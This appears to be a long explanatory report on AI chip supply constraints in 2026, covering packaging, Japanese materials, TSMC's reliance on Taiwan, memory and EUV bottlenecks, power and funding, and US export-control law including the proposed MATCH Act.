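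### Who else can package AI chips?

Outside packaging firms can take over some of the work. Chiam and colleagues report that ASE of Taiwan, with its subsidiary SPIL, and the American firm Amkor have both done CoWoS packaging. Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200 chips for China. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that such firms are expanding as TSMC's own packaging capacity remains short in late 2026. Using ASE does little to reduce dependence on Taiwan, because its main factories are there, but most of Amkor's are elsewhere in Asia.

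Intel offers a different method, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). Intel builds small silicon bridges into the package substrate only where two dies need to exchange data, instead of using a full interposer. Amazon and Google are adopting it for some of their AI chips. But customers have to design for EMIB early, since the connections on their dies must line up with the bridges, so a chip already laid out for CoWoS can't use it.

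EMIB also replaces only the packaging, so a Google chip packaged by Intel still needs logic dies from TSMC, as well as HBM. In July, Wei welcomed the competition because TSMC's packaging shortage was limiting its customers' growth, and more packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers.

### Materials from Japan

Taiwan's chip factories depend on Japanese suppliers. The first three shares below are rough estimates from the early 2020s, and the last two date from August 2026.

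| Material | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | about half |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | about 90% (all Japanese makers) |
| EUV mask blanks | Hoya, AGC | nearly all |
| Insulating film for substrates | Ajinomoto | over 95% |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo | over 90% |

Silicon wafers have the most alternative suppliers, including some in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, is harder to replace. Each EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many. An EUV resist has to form a clean line from relatively few photons, and small impurities can spoil the line. EUV mask blanks, which are masks that have no pattern yet, need dozens of reflective layers with almost no defects.

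Ajinomoto makes the film that separates the layers of copper wiring in a package substrate. Larger AI packages and rising demand are straining the supply of substrates (Uko, 2026, *The ABF substrate data center roadmap*). In August 2026, Ajinomoto reportedly told customers in mainland China that it would cut their supply of the film by 30%. China makes less than 5% of the film it needs (James, 2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*). The cut followed Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports, but the timing alone doesn't show that Ajinomoto was retaliating.

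Nittobo's cloth strengthens the core of the substrate and limits how much it expands when heated. Silicon expands by about 3 millionths of its length per degree. If the substrate expanded by 13 millionths, then as a package 50 millimetres wide cooled by 200 °C after soldering, the substrate would shrink more than the silicon by:

50 mm × (10 × 10⁻⁶) × 200 = 0.1 mm

This is about the width of the solder bumps between them, so the package could warp or its joints could crack. The problem gets worse as packages grow.

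The glass cloth is in short supply. Wang (2026) reported in June that low-expansion cloth was among the scarcest types (*High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*). In August, 小島 (2026) described the shortage as slowing the growth of the whole industry (*〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり*). Nittobo had expanded its capacity for 5G equipment. That demand fell short of its expectations, but the company benefited from the extra capacity when AI demand arrived.

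Nittobo plans to spend another ¥20 billion (about $127 million) and reach 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029, or about 38% growth a year, according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026). In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI chips would grow by more than 50% a year over five years, and in July it said that growth looked even stronger. Revenue is an imperfect guide to demand for cloth because it also reflects prices, but the gap suggests that Nittobo's expansion may not be enough without other suppliers. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the extra investment equals only about 0.2% of TSMC's planned capital spending for 2026.

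### Why a new material takes so long to approve

A competitor in low-expansion cloth first has to find the right glass formula, draw it into fine fibres and weave them into a very thin sheet, and do all of this consistently. Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech are all trying to do so, according to DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026). New capacity becomes useful only after the supplier has improved its yield and customers have approved the product.

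Approving a material takes time because some faults appear slowly. Substrate makers and chip companies repeatedly heat and cool sample packages, and commonly keep others in hot, humid conditions for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If a sample fails, the supplier has to change the material and start again. For a new photoresist, the foundry processes test wafers and compares their yield with the existing material's, which can take another three months for each full trial.

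Foundries have good reason to be cautious about substitute materials. In early 2019, a defective batch of photoresist ruined wafers at one of TSMC's factories in Taiwan and cost the company about $550 million in revenue that quarter. Saving a few dollars per wafer isn't worth such a risk. Buyers are more willing to test alternatives during a shortage, but the tests still take just as long.

Some companies hope to avoid the problem by using substrates with a core of solid glass instead of resin and cloth. These keep their shape better and are getting closer to commercial use, as Yu (2026) reports in *JNTC-TOPPAN glass substrate push signals AI packaging supply-chain shift*. They would reduce the need for Nittobo's cloth, but most designs still use insulating film like Ajinomoto's for the wiring layers on either side of the core.

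### How much is still in Taiwan

TSMC doesn't publish Taiwan's percentage of its leading-edge capacity, but the factory locations in its reports give a fairly clear picture. At the end of 2025, only one of its overseas plants, its first in Arizona, made 5-nanometre-class chips or better, using a 4-nanometre process. In July 2026, TSMC was still preparing 3-nanometre plants in Arizona and Japan. All its volume production at 3 and 2 nanometres was therefore in Taiwan, including every Rubin logic die.

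Those two generations brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the 5-nanometre generation, which includes the 4-nanometre process, brought in another 33%. Even if Arizona had made all the 5-nanometre-generation wafers, Taiwan would have accounted for half the combined revenue. Taiwan's actual share was much higher, because Arizona had only one working plant and TSMC also makes 5-nanometre chips in Taiwan.

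TSMC's own CoWoS production is also in Taiwan. The company's 2025 annual report lists two advanced packaging plants in the United States only as plans. Wafers made in Arizona must therefore go to Taiwan for CoWoS unless an outside firm packages them.

TSMC has financial reasons to keep most production in Taiwan. It expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. Based on its revenue for the second quarter of 2026, that would be between $0.8 billion and $1.6 billion a quarter. It is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, even as it expands abroad.

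North American customers provided 75% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, which gives them some influence over where it builds. Taiwan's government has a more direct say through its National Development Fund, which owned 6.38% of the company in February 2026 and has a seat on the board.

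## Which input limits AI computing power now?

As of December 2026, memory probably limits the output of AI chips more than any other input, with TSMC's 3-nanometre (N3) wafers close behind. EUV machines could become the main limit towards the end of the decade. The concentration index ranks these inputs differently because it does not measure how much suppliers can make.

An input is binding if more of it would yield more chips. Each accelerator needs set amounts of logic, packaging and memory, so output depends on whichever runs out first:

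chips = the smallest of (logic supply ÷ logic per chip), (packaging supply ÷ packaging per chip) and (memory supply ÷ memory per chip)

Suppose the industry gets enough logic each month for 120 chips, enough packaging for 110 and enough memory for 100. It can make 100 chips, and more logic or packaging wouldn't increase that. With 5% more memory it could make 105 chips, but with 20% more it could make only 110, because packaging would run out.

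AI companies can also get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, which buy them in large numbers. Few other products use HBM or CoWoS packaging, so outbidding other buyers for these gains them little, and more supply has to come from new capacity.

### Epoch AI's component study

To find which input limits AI computing power, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's component supply Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The study starts with the number of chips each company sold, inferred largely from revenue, and adds the unsold chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held. It then assigns the components to the quarter in which factories probably used them and divides each quarter's total by estimated world supply.

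The supply estimates are indirect too. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process node by a typical wafer price. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis had estimated 385,000 for the same quarter. For HBM, Epoch AI divides a supplier's revenue by its market share. For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year.

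Epoch AI concludes that packaging was the bottleneck until early 2025 and memory after that. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. Their share fell to 80–85% after TSMC expanded. Their share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose sharply in early 2025, and they were using nearly all of it by the second half of the year. In both 2024 and 2025, they used only about 11% of the world's 3- and 5-nanometre logic wafers.

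A high share alone is weak evidence of scarcity. If a part is useful only in AI chips, AI designers will buy nearly all of it even when it is plentiful. The HBM share also rose partly because US export controls had shut out Chinese buyers, to whom Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone. The low share for logic is more informative, because it means AI designers could still get more wafers by outbidding other customers.

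### The shortage of 3-nanometre wafers

That became harder in 2026. The 11% figure combines two generations of wafers, and most AI chips in 2025 still used the older, 5-nanometre one. Rubin and its main rivals use the newer generation, N3, which made up only about 41% of the combined supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. Their total includes AI servers' general-purpose processors and networking chips, which Epoch AI's study leaves out. They expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some production steps to other factories. TSMC could not install more machines, because it had run out of cleanroom, the dust-free factory space where they operate.

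Phone makers were the most likely source of extra wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that giving AI designers a quarter of the N3 wafers planned for phones in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. But those GPUs would also need 5.6 million stacks of HBM4, nearly as many as Nvidia would use in ten months at the rate it was shipping Rubin at the start of December.

TSMC has since announced another N3 factory in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to a transcript of its October 2026 investor call. Wei said then that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, as Yicai reported. But the company expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026).

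The packaging shortage has eased but not ended. TrendForce projected that the gap between supply and demand for TSMC's CoWoS packaging would narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, according to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for chips it doesn't have enough wafers to make.

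All three components are very close to their limits, and Nvidia's design choices may be the best clue to which is scarcest. The company has tested versions of Rubin Ultra with much less memory and asked for shorter HBM stacks. If it were short mainly of logic, it would have little reason to reduce the memory per die. Shorter stacks also help with heat and packaging yield, so this evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that memory is the tighter limit.

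### The memory shortage in late 2026

The price of ordinary DRAM has risen more than fivefold in a year. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, told investors that his suppliers were not delivering enough under their contracts. The company had to buy the rest on the open market at 30–50% above the contract price.

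World DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Shipments had barely grown from a year earlier, so the average price per bit was about 4.5 times as high.

SK Hynix sold its entire 2026 output in advance and stopped taking new orders for its main products, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). By October, the company also had long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Epoch AI adds that major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them. These offers suggest that customers can't get enough memory through ordinary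 orders.

Even with higher HBM prices in 2027, manufacturers may not switch lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 a gigabit that year, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the memory for one Rubin GPU would cost between $6,900 and $12,700. But HBM needs about three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, so even at $5.50 a gigabit, a wafer of HBM would earn less than two-thirds as much as a wafer of DDR5 at September's contract price. This comparison is rough because large customers often pay less under long-term contracts.

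### Fewer phones and dearer PCs

CSIS expects data centres to use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, which leaves little for other buyers. In June, US trade associations for carmakers, medical device manufacturers, retailers and other industries asked the Trump administration to act on the memory shortage. The research firm IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026. Apple raised the price of its iPhone 18 Pro models by $100 and then reportedly ordered fewer parts for them, according to Herbst.

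Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, estimated the effect on an iPhone in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026. The phone has about 12 gigabytes of DRAM, which used to cost roughly $50. At $12 a gigabyte, it would cost nearly $150. By September the contract price of DDR5 was equivalent to $24 a gigabyte, although phones use a different type of DRAM. The increase affects cheaper phones more, because memory makes up a larger part of their cost and their makers have smaller profit margins. Patel expected phone sales to fall 27% in 2026, from about 1.1 billion to 800 million. IDC's later forecast is considerably milder.

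Weaker sales of phones and PCs free a limited amount of memory for AI. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut in consumer shipments would release 7% of the world's DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. But HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the same production lines could make only about 20–27% more HBM. Manufacturers had probably also planned for some of this decline.

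Memory makers also cannot switch freely between products. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that, according to TrendForce, makers of server memory have tried to supply more of the modules customers want but lack parts, testing and packaging capacity, and flexible production lines. TrendForce also warns that supplies of PC memory may shrink in 2027 as manufacturers move more capacity to servers.

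### Will the shortage last until 2030?

SK Hynix has warned that it could. Chen of Team Group expects supply and demand to balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Both companies benefit when customers believe such forecasts, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 80%.

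Manufacturers may also be making the shortage worse. IDC (2026) attributes it mainly to AI demand but partly to "deliberate supply discipline", meaning the main producers have put profit ahead of volume. In October, industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. Total output is unlikely to fall that far, since world shipments were still growing slightly in the third quarter. The figure more plausibly refers to the supply left for customers without priority.

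Construction times are better evidence for forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Memory companies lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. Patel says prices took a long time to rise enough to change their minds, and a new factory takes about two years to build. He therefore expects little new space for machines before late 2027 or 2028. Micron has tried to save time by buying an existing factory from a Taiwanese maker of older chips.

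Forecasts beyond 2028 depend on demand, which the industry has misjudged before. In the first quarter of 2023, companies held 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School notes that memory booms have always ended when new factories started production. The analyst Ben Bajarin explains in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* that fear of another glut makes chipmakers cautious about expanding. Their caution could prolong this shortage.

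Hoarding makes demand harder to judge. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, published by Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, describes reports of hoarding by both street traders and large manufacturers. If a company needs 100 chips but orders 150 to be safe, suppliers see 50% more demand than there is, and the company may cancel the extra orders as soon as deliveries improve.

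Analysts already expect prices to rise more slowly. TrendForce forecasts that ordinary DRAM prices will rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, then 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% in the four quarters of 2027. The 2027 increases would leave prices 8–31% higher than at the end of 2026. The forecast implies that the shortage will last through 2027, but it offers little support for SK Hynix's warning about 2030. SK Hynix's shareholders also seem doubtful, as its shares in late October were down by about half from their mid-year peak.

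### How many gigawatts could EUV machines support?

Patel expects the limit to move to EUV machines in 2028 or 2029, once chipmakers have built enough factories to put them in. He measures the limit in gigawatts (GW), the electrical power that the chips draw when they run, and starts with the wafers needed for 1 GW of Rubin systems:

- 55,000 N3 wafers, each with about 20 EUV exposures, or 1.1 million exposures in all
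- 6,000 wafers of the 5-nanometre generation and 170,000 DRAM wafers, which bring the total to about 2 million

He assumes that an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 machines per GW. Chipmakers had 250–300 EUV machines in early 2026. He expected ASML to add 70 that year and 80 the next, rising to 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. These could produce chips for 200 GW of data centres a year (700 ÷ 3.5).

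The machines' speed is the most uncertain number. ASML rates its current machine at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. Older machines are slower, and factories often run below the rated speed because a longer exposure prints cleaner lines. But Patel ignores future improvements for simplicity. His other big assumption, which he acknowledges, is that AI gets all the machines, although phones, PCs and ordinary servers need them too. The table shows how the limit for 700 machines changes with their speed and the share used for AI.

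| Average wafers per hour | All capacity for AI | Half for AI | A quarter for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 207 GW | 103 GW | 52 GW |
| 150 | 414 GW | 207 GW | 103 GW |
| 230 | 635 GW | 317 GW | 159 GW |

The highest figure in the table is more than twelve times the lowest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year. Patel considers this achievable because it is about a quarter of his 200 GW figure. In the table's least favourable case, OpenAI would need every AI chip in the world to reach that rate.

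The number of new machines matters less than their speed, because most of the 2030 fleet will have been in use for years. ASML's July plan would increase output to about 110 machines a year by 2028, a faster increase than Patel assumed. If output then stayed at that level, the fleet would grow to about 755 machines and the limit would rise by only 8%.

Other inputs would probably run short well before chipmakers reached 200 GW. That much capacity would take 11 million N3 wafers a year, nearly seven times TSMC's rate of output in late 2025. It would also take 34 million DRAM wafers, more than the whole world now makes in a year. CSIS reports that OpenAI's 2025 agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month equaled about 40% of world output, which implies a total of some 27 million a year. Patel's calculation is therefore useful as an upper limit but poor as a forecast of what the industry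 will build.

Price is unlikely to be limiting the supply of EUV machines. The 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion and last for years, while a gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion. ASML warned in October that it could not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, which suggests the shortage may come a little sooner than Patel expected. That month, TSMC also described the supply of chipmaking equipment as tight.

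Patel thinks chipmakers might get around the limit by making AI chips in older factories that don't use EUV, if computing power became valuable enough. But he warns that such chips would lose more performance than expected from their arithmetic rates, because large models run on many chips at once and data move far more slowly between chips than within one. He says Nvidia's Blackwell chips can generate text about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips, although their arithmetic rates differ much less. Both chips use TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, so the gap comes from design, packaging and networking. A new chip for an older process could copy some of these improvements, so the example is a weaker argument against older factories than Patel intends. Memory would remain a problem, because the newest HBM also relies on EUV.

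### Electricity and money

Finished chips need a building with power and cooling before they can run. At an industry forum in October 2026, research firms named power and grid connections, construction speed, immature technology and funding as obstacles to new data centres (Liu, 2026, *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*). Patel acknowledges that construction delays have kept some cloud companies from delivering all the capacity they promised.

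Patel still expects chips to be the tighter limit, mainly because a data centre takes less than a year to build and a chip factory takes two to three. If the grid can't supply enough power, data centre owners can turn to many other sources, including ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. These cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of running a chip. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to run, and that doubling the price of power would raise this to about $1.50. His argument is stronger on cost than on speed, since permits and a shortage of electricians can delay a site even if its owner is willing to pay more.

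By early 2026, some AI developers were paying as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s on contracts of two to three years. High rents show that working computers were scarce, but rents would also rise if companies had plenty of chips and nowhere to plug them in. Companies in that position, though, would have little reason to pay more than five times as much for memory. TSMC also reported in October that demand still exceeded supply. Before it expands, it checks demand against data centre construction, power supply and customers' finances, and it has sent staff to inspect sites in the United States. Its assessment carries more weight than most suppliers' because it would be left with idle factories if it were wrong.

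Buyers could afford the available chips in 2026, so money was not the limiting input. Extra spending mostly raised prices, as DRAM revenue and shipments show. A richer company could get a larger share of the supply, but the industry could not get much more memory in the short run by spending more.

This could change in 2027. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that the largest cloud companies will increase capital spending by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that memory, including flash storage, will take 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If their 2025 spending is set at 100, their total spending would rise from 198 in 2026 to 297 in 2027, but their spending on everything except memory would fall from 105 to 95. That would leave about 9% less for processors, buildings and power.

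The 68% seems high. Patel put memory at about 30% of these companies' spending for 2026, though he made that estimate before much of the price rise. But even a smaller share would make each data centre more expensive, and investors already worry about whether AI spending will pay off. If the big US technology companies cut back, the memory shortage could end without any new factories, and the Bank of Korea estimates that South Korea's exports could be as much as $100 billion lower than the bank had forecast.

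### Do more efficient models loosen the limit?

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation, so the chip shortage matters less each year for any fixed task. A company that only wants to match last year's best model needs fewer chips than that model's developers did, which helps developers and countries with limited supplies.

Demand for chips falls only if efficiency grows faster than use. If a task needs a tenth as much computation as before but people run 20 times as many tasks, they need twice as many chips. Patel argues that use has been growing faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 costs less to run than GPT-4 did, so an H100 can produce more text with it, and the text is worth more to customers. He concludes that an H100 was worth more in early 2026 than three years earlier, even though Nvidia had released much better chips since.

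The H100 rents support him, because without strong growth in demand the rent on an old chip should fall as better ones arrive. Patel describes a common argument that an H100 should be worth only about $1 an hour by 2026, and accepts that rents would fall that far if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chips. But the evidence covers a period when people were quickly finding new uses for AI models. If the models stopped improving, or customers ran out of profitable tasks for them, further efficiency gains could reduce demand for chips. Companies competing to build the best model also tend to use what they save through efficiency to train a larger one, so these gains ease the limit less for them than for everyone else.

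### Training one model and serving many users

A company needs a great many chips to train a frontier model, but only a small part of world supply. Nvidia shipped at least 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month in late 2026. If a developer used one month's shipments for 90 days and got 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, it could perform:

72,000 × (4 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ operations

This is more than 40 times the usual outside estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The chips for a training run have to exchange data constantly, so they usually sit at one site or a few closely linked ones. For a leading developer, finding enough electricity in one place may be harder than buying the chips.

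Serving users is easier to spread across sites than training is. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, ran its main model on groups of 160 GPUs, according to Patel, and a company can put such groups wherever it finds space and power. But it needs more groups as its business grows. Patel estimated in early 2026 that if Anthropic kept adding $6 billion of annual revenue every month, it would need about 4 GW of extra capacity within ten months just to serve customers, when it had only 2 to 2.5 GW for all purposes. He was extrapolating from very little data, but the example shows how quickly the capacity needed to serve users can outgrow the capacity used for training.

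Training AI models and running them for customers compete for many of the same chips. Reinforcement learning adds to the competition, and researchers need chips for experiments as well as for the final training run. When supply is short, a large developer can keep chips for training by raising prices or limiting customers' use. Patel blamed a shortage of computing power for Claude's poor reliability in early 2026 and expected Anthropic to have to turn away demand.

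Smaller developers have less computing power to ration. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every specialised AI cloud provider they knew for a small cluster of GPUs, but other customers had already reserved all the GPUs.

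## How far does US law reach into foreign supply?

US export controls apply to most advanced chips, memory and chipmaking tools bound for China, even when foreign companies make them abroad. But for the most important foreign tools, which come from the Netherlands and Japan, the United States has mostly relied on those countries' governments to impose their own restrictions. The MATCH Act, a bill close to passage in December 2026, would require the United States to act alone if an ally refused.

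### When a foreign product falls under US law

The Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether an exporter needs a licence based on the product, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. The Commerce Control List describes products in technical terms and gives each a code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the codes for AI chips and the computers that contain them, 3A090 and 4A090, use performance thresholds. The separate Entity List names foreign companies and institutions, and exporters usually need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, however ordinary. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and SMIC, China's largest foundry, since 2020.

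Neither list matters unless the product is covered by US export rules in the first place. Products made in the United States are covered wherever they go. A product made abroad can be covered in two ways, and the older test looks at what it contains:

US share = value of controlled US parts and software ÷ price of the product

For most sales to China, US export rules apply to a foreign-made product if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value. Content is "controlled" if it would itself need a licence to go to China. Lawyers call this the *de minimis* rule because it exempts products with little US content. The Bureau of Industry and Security has set the threshold at zero for some products, including certain lithography machines.

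The foreign direct product rule instead applies based on how a product is made. It covers a foreign product that results directly from certain US technology or software, or that comes from a factory whose main equipment results directly from such technology or software, even if the product contains no American parts. Each version of the rule applies only to specified products, destinations or buyers, so it doesn't cover everything made with US machines.

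### A Korean memory stack for a Chinese buyer

Suppose SK Hynix wants to sell an HBM4 stack to a Chinese designer of AI chips. At TrendForce's forecast prices for 2027, a 36-gigabyte stack costs about $860 to $1,580. For controlled US content to exceed 25% of the price, even the cheapest stack would have to contain more than $215 of it. The stack is very unlikely to contain that much, because its memory dies are Korean and its base die is Taiwanese.

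The foreign direct product rule, by contrast, does cover SK Hynix's HBM stacks for Nvidia's Rubin. Since December 2024, the Control List has included HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A Rubin stack delivers 2,400 gigabytes a second, so it would need an area of at least 1,200 square millimetres to fall outside the control. The largest die that a standard lithography machine can expose is 858 square millimetres. SK Hynix also makes its memory with American tools, so it needs a US licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse.

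Changing the product or the buyer changes the result:

| Sale by SK Hynix | US licence needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 to a Chinese AI chip designer | Yes | Listed product, made with US tools, going to China |
| DDR5 to an unlisted Chinese phone maker | No | Ordinary memory, and the buyer is not restricted |
| DDR5 to Huawei | Yes | A version of the rule aimed at Huawei covers ordinary chips too |
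| HBM4 to TSMC in Taiwan, for Nvidia | No | Neither the destination nor the buyer is restricted |

SK Hynix is a Korean company selling a product made in Korea, but it has strong reasons to comply. The Bureau can fine a foreign company or cut it off from the American machines, spare parts and software that its factories need.

Enforcement is harder once a product has been sold. Ansari points out that the controls assume someone can verify who ends up using a chip and detect diversion through other countries, but provide no means of doing either. On 8 December 2026, the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that businessmen had diverted servers with Nvidia chips to China on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

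### Pressing some allies and bypassing others

Washington at first relied on pressure rather than a US rule. EUV machines already needed a Dutch export licence when ASML prepared its first EUV sale to China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) recounts that the Dutch government blocked the sale at the last minute in 2019, under heavy US pressure.

The United States bypassed its allies when it restricted Huawei's chip supply. In May 2020, the Bureau extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chips that Huawei had designed, and in August it added chips that Huawei bought from other companies. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September, although Taiwan had passed no law requiring it to.

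The Bureau's October 2022 rules used the same approach for AI chips, so Chinese designers could no longer order chips above certain performance levels from TSMC. The rules for chipmaking tools were narrower. They stopped American companies from equipping China's advanced factories and barred US citizens and residents from helping those factories, but left ASML and Tokyo Electron largely free to sell. American toolmakers complained that foreign rivals could take their orders.

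Washington then spent months negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments, which agreed in January 2023 to adopt their own controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines in September. Neither country named China in its rules. Washington persuaded the two governments more than it bypassed them, but it also put pressure on them. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes the Dutch controls as aligned with that pressure.

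The Dutch rules left out two somewhat older immersion models, and in October 2023 the Bureau claimed authority over them. It set the *de minimis* threshold to zero for such machines if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory and the exporting country did not control them itself. ASML therefore had to apply to Washington for licenses to ship these models to those factories. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its own controls to the same models, so ASML began applying to The Hague instead, and the Dutch government regained the right to decide.

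The rules of December 2024 treated allies unequally. The Bureau extended the foreign direct product rule to many more foreign chipmaking tools, but exempted those from countries with similar controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. It did not exempt tools from South Korea or Taiwan. The rules also introduced the HBM control, which mainly affected South Korea because it makes most of the world's HBM. South Korea had no such control of its own, and the US didn't need its consent to impose one. Exporters had until the end of the month to comply, which helps explain why Samsung shipped so much HBM to China that December.

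More recently, the Bureau has moved from controlling products to controlling their use. The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reports in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) that the Bureau issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026. IO+ describes the change as closing a loophole that let restricted countries use AI chips in foreign data centres.

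### Korean and Taiwanese plants in China

The tool controls also affect factories in China owned by companies from US allies and partners. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash in Dalian, and TSMC makes older types of logic chip in Nanjing. All these plants need American tools and spare parts.

In October 2022, the Bureau gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC permission to continue for one year. It then replaced the temporary permissions with open-ended ones under its "validated end user" programme for trusted customers, in October 2023 for Samsung and SK Hynix and in 2024 for TSMC. Their plants could then import approved American equipment without applying for a licence each time.

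The Bureau announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw this status from the Korean companies at the end of the year, and TSMC soon learned it would lose its status too. The Bureau said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but nothing that would expand or upgrade them. It expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. Before the deadline, the Bureau agreed to approve a year's supplies at a time, and the companies received permission for 2026.

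Neither Seoul nor Taipei could veto these changes, though lobbying probably helped soften them. The companies can still operate, but they have to plan factories meant to run for decades under one-year permissions. Washington also has a reason not to press too hard. SK Hynix makes a large part of its ordinary DRAM in Wuxi, and stopping that plant would worsen a memory shortage that already affects American buyers.

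### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. Its sponsors argue that the existing rules leave gaps between allies. Chinese companies spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+, and over 300 are now thought to be running in China.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), in the version introduced on 13 April, would ban the sale of certain equipment to anyone in China, with an exception for existing foreign-owned plants. The ban would cover:

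- all immersion DUV machines
- tools that etch or fill the through-silicon vias in HBM
- equipment for etching at very low temperatures and for depositing cobalt
- everything that already needs a licence to go to China
- other tools and components that Chinese companies can't yet make well enough or in sufficient numbers

"Sufficient" means enough to meet 75% of demand in China and the other countries the bill covers. A Chinese tool would count as good enough only if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be equally willing to use it. The bill is therefore meant to leave out products for which China no longer needs foreign suppliers.

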